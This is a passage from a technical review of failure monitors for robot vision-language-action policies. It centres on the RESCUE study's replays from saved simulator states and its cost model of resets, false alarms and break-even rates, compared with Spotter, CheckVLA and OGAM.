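The agent failed 76% of the time on its own and the stronger model could often finish the task, so even the ordinary failure predictor raised success by 13 points. Training on the results of interventions added another 8 points with fewer handovers. Zhang and colleagues could not determine how much of this gain came from better handovers and how much from better decisions to give up. Collecting the training data took about twice as long as recording ordinary outcomes and required an environment that can return to an exact earlier state, which in robotics usually means a simulator.

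Rescue rates also depend on whether a failure produces an error signal. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran about 720,000 attempts by language-model agents with different models and kinds of help. On one question-answering benchmark, feeding errors back to the agent repaired 77% of the failures that had produced an error signal and 1% of those that had not. On spreadsheet tasks, the rates were much closer, at 22% and 17%. A written guide tuned for one model lowered another model's score from 62.0% to 13.6%, so a rescue or harm rate measured on one model does little to predict the rate on another.

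### RESCUE: replaying failures from saved states

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied this kind of test to robot policies with a method called RESCUE. It saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy at the end of every action chunk. It later restores each state and continues the episode several times, with and without an intervention, to separate the intervention's effect from luck.

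The team recorded 1,562 ordinary episodes of the VLAs OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on LIBERO-Spatial and the harder LIBERO-Plus, including 262 failures. From the saved states, it ran 128,340 continuations, which it calls branches. In some branches the policy carried on, and in the others the arm first performed a fixed recovery movement. The arm froze, lowered and opened the gripper if the policy's last gripper command met a set condition, and then drew back before the policy resumed. The movement took 20 or 30 steps, which counted towards the episode's 220-step limit.

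A state counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from that state is at least 50%. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four runs are not enough. States near the 50% threshold got 16 runs instead of four.

#### How many failures were recoverable

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of its LIBERO-Plus episodes. A saved state counts as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it is at least 50%. Only 14 of the failures contained a recoverable state if the policy carried on, and 34 did when the scripted recovery was also available. The other 32 had no recoverable state with either option.

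The chance to recover often ended early. In the 14 failures that were recoverable by carrying on, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44. With the scripted recovery, the median was step 64. One tested monitor, which counts the chunks since the gripper last moved more than a centimetre, raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

A late alarm doesn't necessarily mean the monitor is bad. Alarms at random times also came after the last recoverable state in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because that state came so early. The chance of recovery also doesn't always fall steadily. In 8 of 20 closely studied failures, the scripted recovery had a poor chance of working at one point and a better chance later.

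The script did not help every policy. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either option. When the team weakened OpenVLA-OFT by disturbing its movements, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 of 51 to 43 in one setting and from 51 of 87 to 41 in another. A recovery movement therefore needs to be tested on each policy, even if it has worked on a similar one.

### What a reset has to earn

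RESCUE also evaluates a simple intervention in which the robot stops, someone resets the scene, and the robot starts a new attempt. Stopping cannot make the current attempt succeed. Because a failed attempt needs a reset anyway, stopping early only saves the time the robot would have spent failing. A false alarm causes an unnecessary reset.

The cost model sets the price of a reset at 1 and the price of a median successful episode at 0.1. With OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, that episode lasts 97 steps, so each step costs *c* = 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103. The other inputs for the monitor that counts chunks without progress are:

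| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate, *p* | 13.72% |
| Share of failures with an alarm, *R* | 87.9% |
| Mean step of these alarms | 133 |
| Length of a failed episode | 220 steps |
| Mean step of false alarms | 61.9 |
| Usual length of the episodes they interrupt | 116 steps |
| Cost of a completed task without alarms | 0.297 |

The break-even false-alarm rate follows in four steps:

1. A correct alarm saves the remaining steps of the failed episode: 0.00103 × (220 − 133) = 0.090.
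2. A false alarm costs one reset and a whole new task completion, minus the rest of the interrupted episode: 1 + 0.297 − 0.00103 × (116 − 61.9) = 1.241.
3. For every successful episode there are *p*/(1 − *p*) = 0.159 failures, and the monitor catches 87.9% of them, which gives 0.140 correct alarms.
4. The savings equal the costs when the false-alarm rate is 0.140 × 0.090/1.241 = 1.01%.

The monitor's threshold was meant to give a 5% false alarm rate, but the rate on new episodes was 7.25%. As a result, the robot needed 0.0835 more resets per completed task than with no monitor, a 28% increase.

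One false alarm cancels the savings from about 14 correct ones, so alarms would have to be right 93% of the time to break even. This monitor's alarms were right 66% of the time. A detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save more per failure, but its false alarms would still outweigh those savings if they occurred in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes, depending on the policy and on when the false alarms occur.

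#### Good scores, higher costs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then compared this cost test with the usual measures on 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set. For each, they checked three versions of AUROC, the timing measure AUCPDT, and whether alarms tended to come while recovery was still possible. The monitors passed 61 of these 75 checks, but none of the 15 combinations showed a lower cost than never intervening. The checks overlap, so they are not 75 independent tests.

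Episode length explains part of the high scores, as in the clock tests described earlier. Every failure in the data ran to the limit of 220 steps, and a score that only counted the chunks that had passed reached an AUROC of 1.0 in every test. When the team scored only an early part of each episode, the AUROC of the monitor that counts chunks without progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637. *EgoOddball*, by Li and colleagues, tested how much the camera contributes. In 1,248 simulated episodes, adding images to the robot's state and actions raised AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 that the team had set in advance as useful.

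Lowering the number of alarms did not solve the cost problem either. RESCUE chose new thresholds to minimise cost on validation data for eight combinations of a monitor and an intervention. In five of them, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data. The best of the other three saved 0.006 resets per task, which could easily be due to chance.

#### How much depends on the assumptions

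These results come from simulations of two policies, with assumed costs. The team varied the assumed price of time, and the monitor still lost money when a successful episode cost half as much as a reset. Another assumption is that each new attempt is a fresh draw from the same mix of tasks. If the robot has to repeat the task it just failed, it may well fail again, which makes resets less useful than the formula implies.

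Since every failure was a timeout, an early alarm never prevented a broken object or a collision. By the same formula, if each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, the monitor would break even. That much damage is a modest assumption for a robot that handles glasses.

RESCUE tested only one recovery movement, a fixed script, so it doesn't show what a learned recovery or a VLM's repair could achieve. Its results are a reason to be cautious about stopping and resetting a policy that usually succeeds, but they don't establish that supervisors in general are useless.

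### When supervision paid off

Results were better with weaker policies. On weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a SAFE-style monitor reduced resets per completed task in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043, for a policy that failed in 34% of episodes. The count of zero in 15 has wider margins of error because it treats variants of the same task as related, which may be why it does not include these reductions. On the stronger policy, the same kind of monitor raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful episodes instead of the intended 5%, and added 0.5 resets per task.

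The harm from alarms also fell by a factor of 3 to 13 when they triggered the scripted recovery, a milder intervention than a reset. Even then, no monitor showed a clear benefit on the two main test sets.

Several papers from earlier sections report net gains in task success, including those on FPC-VLA, Liu and colleagues' CheckVLA and Li and colleagues' Spotter. CheckVLA gained 7.5 points in undisturbed episodes, with a harm rate of only 2.7%. After an alarm, these systems all adjust a movement or repair a step, and the policy then continues the same attempt without a scene reset.

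#### Failure rate and intervention cost

The table uses the break-even formula to show how much the failure rate and the reset penalty matter in the OpenVLA-OFT example, with all other inputs kept the same. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

| Failure rate | Price of a reset | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Ten successful episodes | 1.0% |
| 50% | Ten successful episodes | 3.5% |
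| 14% | One successful episode | 6.3% |
| 50% | One successful episode | 16.7% |

This monitor would be worthwhile if resets carried a smaller penalty and the policy failed more often, but not with either change alone. The reset penalty has the larger effect here, because a policy that often fails is also likely to fail on the new attempt after a false alarm. A high failure rate was not enough in practice either. On a weakened policy that failed in 58% of episodes, the same monitor raised false alarms in 9.7% of successful episodes and still added 0.26 resets per task.

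Pacaud and colleagues' real-arm test shows the influence of the failure rate more directly. With their untrained VLM supervisor, the robot succeeded in 6 fewer of 60 episodes when nobody disturbed it, but in 16 more when someone did. Without the supervisor, it failed in 43% of the undisturbed episodes and 85% of the disturbed ones. The type of failure also differed. A second attempt is especially useful after someone has moved the object, so the rescue rate probably rose too.

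These two factors explain much of the difference between the results, but the studies also measure different things. RESCUE measures what it takes to eventually complete a task, while the systems with net gains mostly count successful episodes. With a Qwen judge and no example episode, Spotter raised Cosmos Policy's success on RoboCasa from 67.9% to 71.7%, but the average episode took 181 seconds instead of 63. By RESCUE's standard, if the robot repeats failed attempts until it succeeds, a completed task takes about 252 seconds with Spotter and 93 without, with 0.39 failures per completed task instead of 0.47. The extra time is worthwhile only if a failure is worse than losing about 34 minutes of robot time.

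That may be true if a failure breaks something or someone has to drive to the site, but not if someone nearby can put the object back. On Spotter's real arm, failures per completed task fell by much more, from 0.88 to 0.20, so the same delay could be worthwhile there even if each failure were far less serious.

### Is a miss worse than a false alarm?

Designers disagree about whether to put avoiding missed failures or avoiding false alarms first. Li and colleagues accept many false alarms in Spotter's first check because they consider a miss far worse. Liu and colleagues cap false alarms at 5% in CheckVLA because a single unnecessary intervention can ruin an episode that was going well.

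*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a 5% cap. Its monitor tracks how a VLA divides its attention between the objects named in the instruction, other objects and the gripper. It stops the robot if this pattern differs from that of successful episodes for three seconds. In recorded simulations with reworded instructions, it would have stopped 87% to 100% of failed episodes and 3% to 5% of successful ones, saving 39% to 72% of the time spent on failures.

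These detection results are strong, but whether stopping would lower costs again depends on how often the policy fails. If a policy fails in 14% of episodes, then with RESCUE's prices and episode lengths, savings of this size would justify false alarms in at most about 1% to 2% of successful episodes. If it fails in half of episodes, the limit would be about 3% to 7%. The four policies in the OGAM tests failed in 8% to 52% of episodes, so stopping would probably lower costs for only some of them.

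Darwish and colleagues also gave the four policies 24 feasible instructions from outside the benchmark, and none of the policies completed any of them. When every attempt fails, no alarm can be false, and stopping early saves time. But retrying with the same policy is pointless, so the robot needs a different policy or help from a person.

The same disagreement extends to the timing of alarms. AUCPDT scores the earliest alarms highest. *PREFAIL* (2026), which predicts failures in fast lifting and placing, favours alarms close to the deadline, the last moment the robot could still act. It divides the time of a correct alarm by the time of the deadline, and the ideal score is 1. If the deadline is step 100, an alarm at step 95 scores 0.95 and one at step 40 scores 0.40. An alarm after the deadline counts as a false alarm. Favouring late alarms makes sense when the robot loses time by stopping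 early and the deadline is well known. In RESCUE's data, the last recoverable state varied widely and was hard to recognise, so waiting would be risky.

A miss loses only the part of the task's value that an intervention could have saved. A single repair by Spotter rescued 10% to 20% of failures, so eight or nine out of ten tasks with a missed failure would have failed even with a repair attempt. In RESCUE's reset model, when there is no damage to prevent, a miss loses only the time that a correct alarm would have saved, equal to 0.09 resets.

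The loss from a false alarm varies even more. It equals 1.24 resets in RESCUE's example but is almost nothing for a flag from Spotter's first check, which only triggers a second check. Spotter's low threshold and CheckVLA's strict one therefore apply to different decisions. About 85% of the interventions by Spotter's Qwen version were needed. That would be more than enough for a repair that seldom spoils a good attempt, but RESCUE's resets require 93%.
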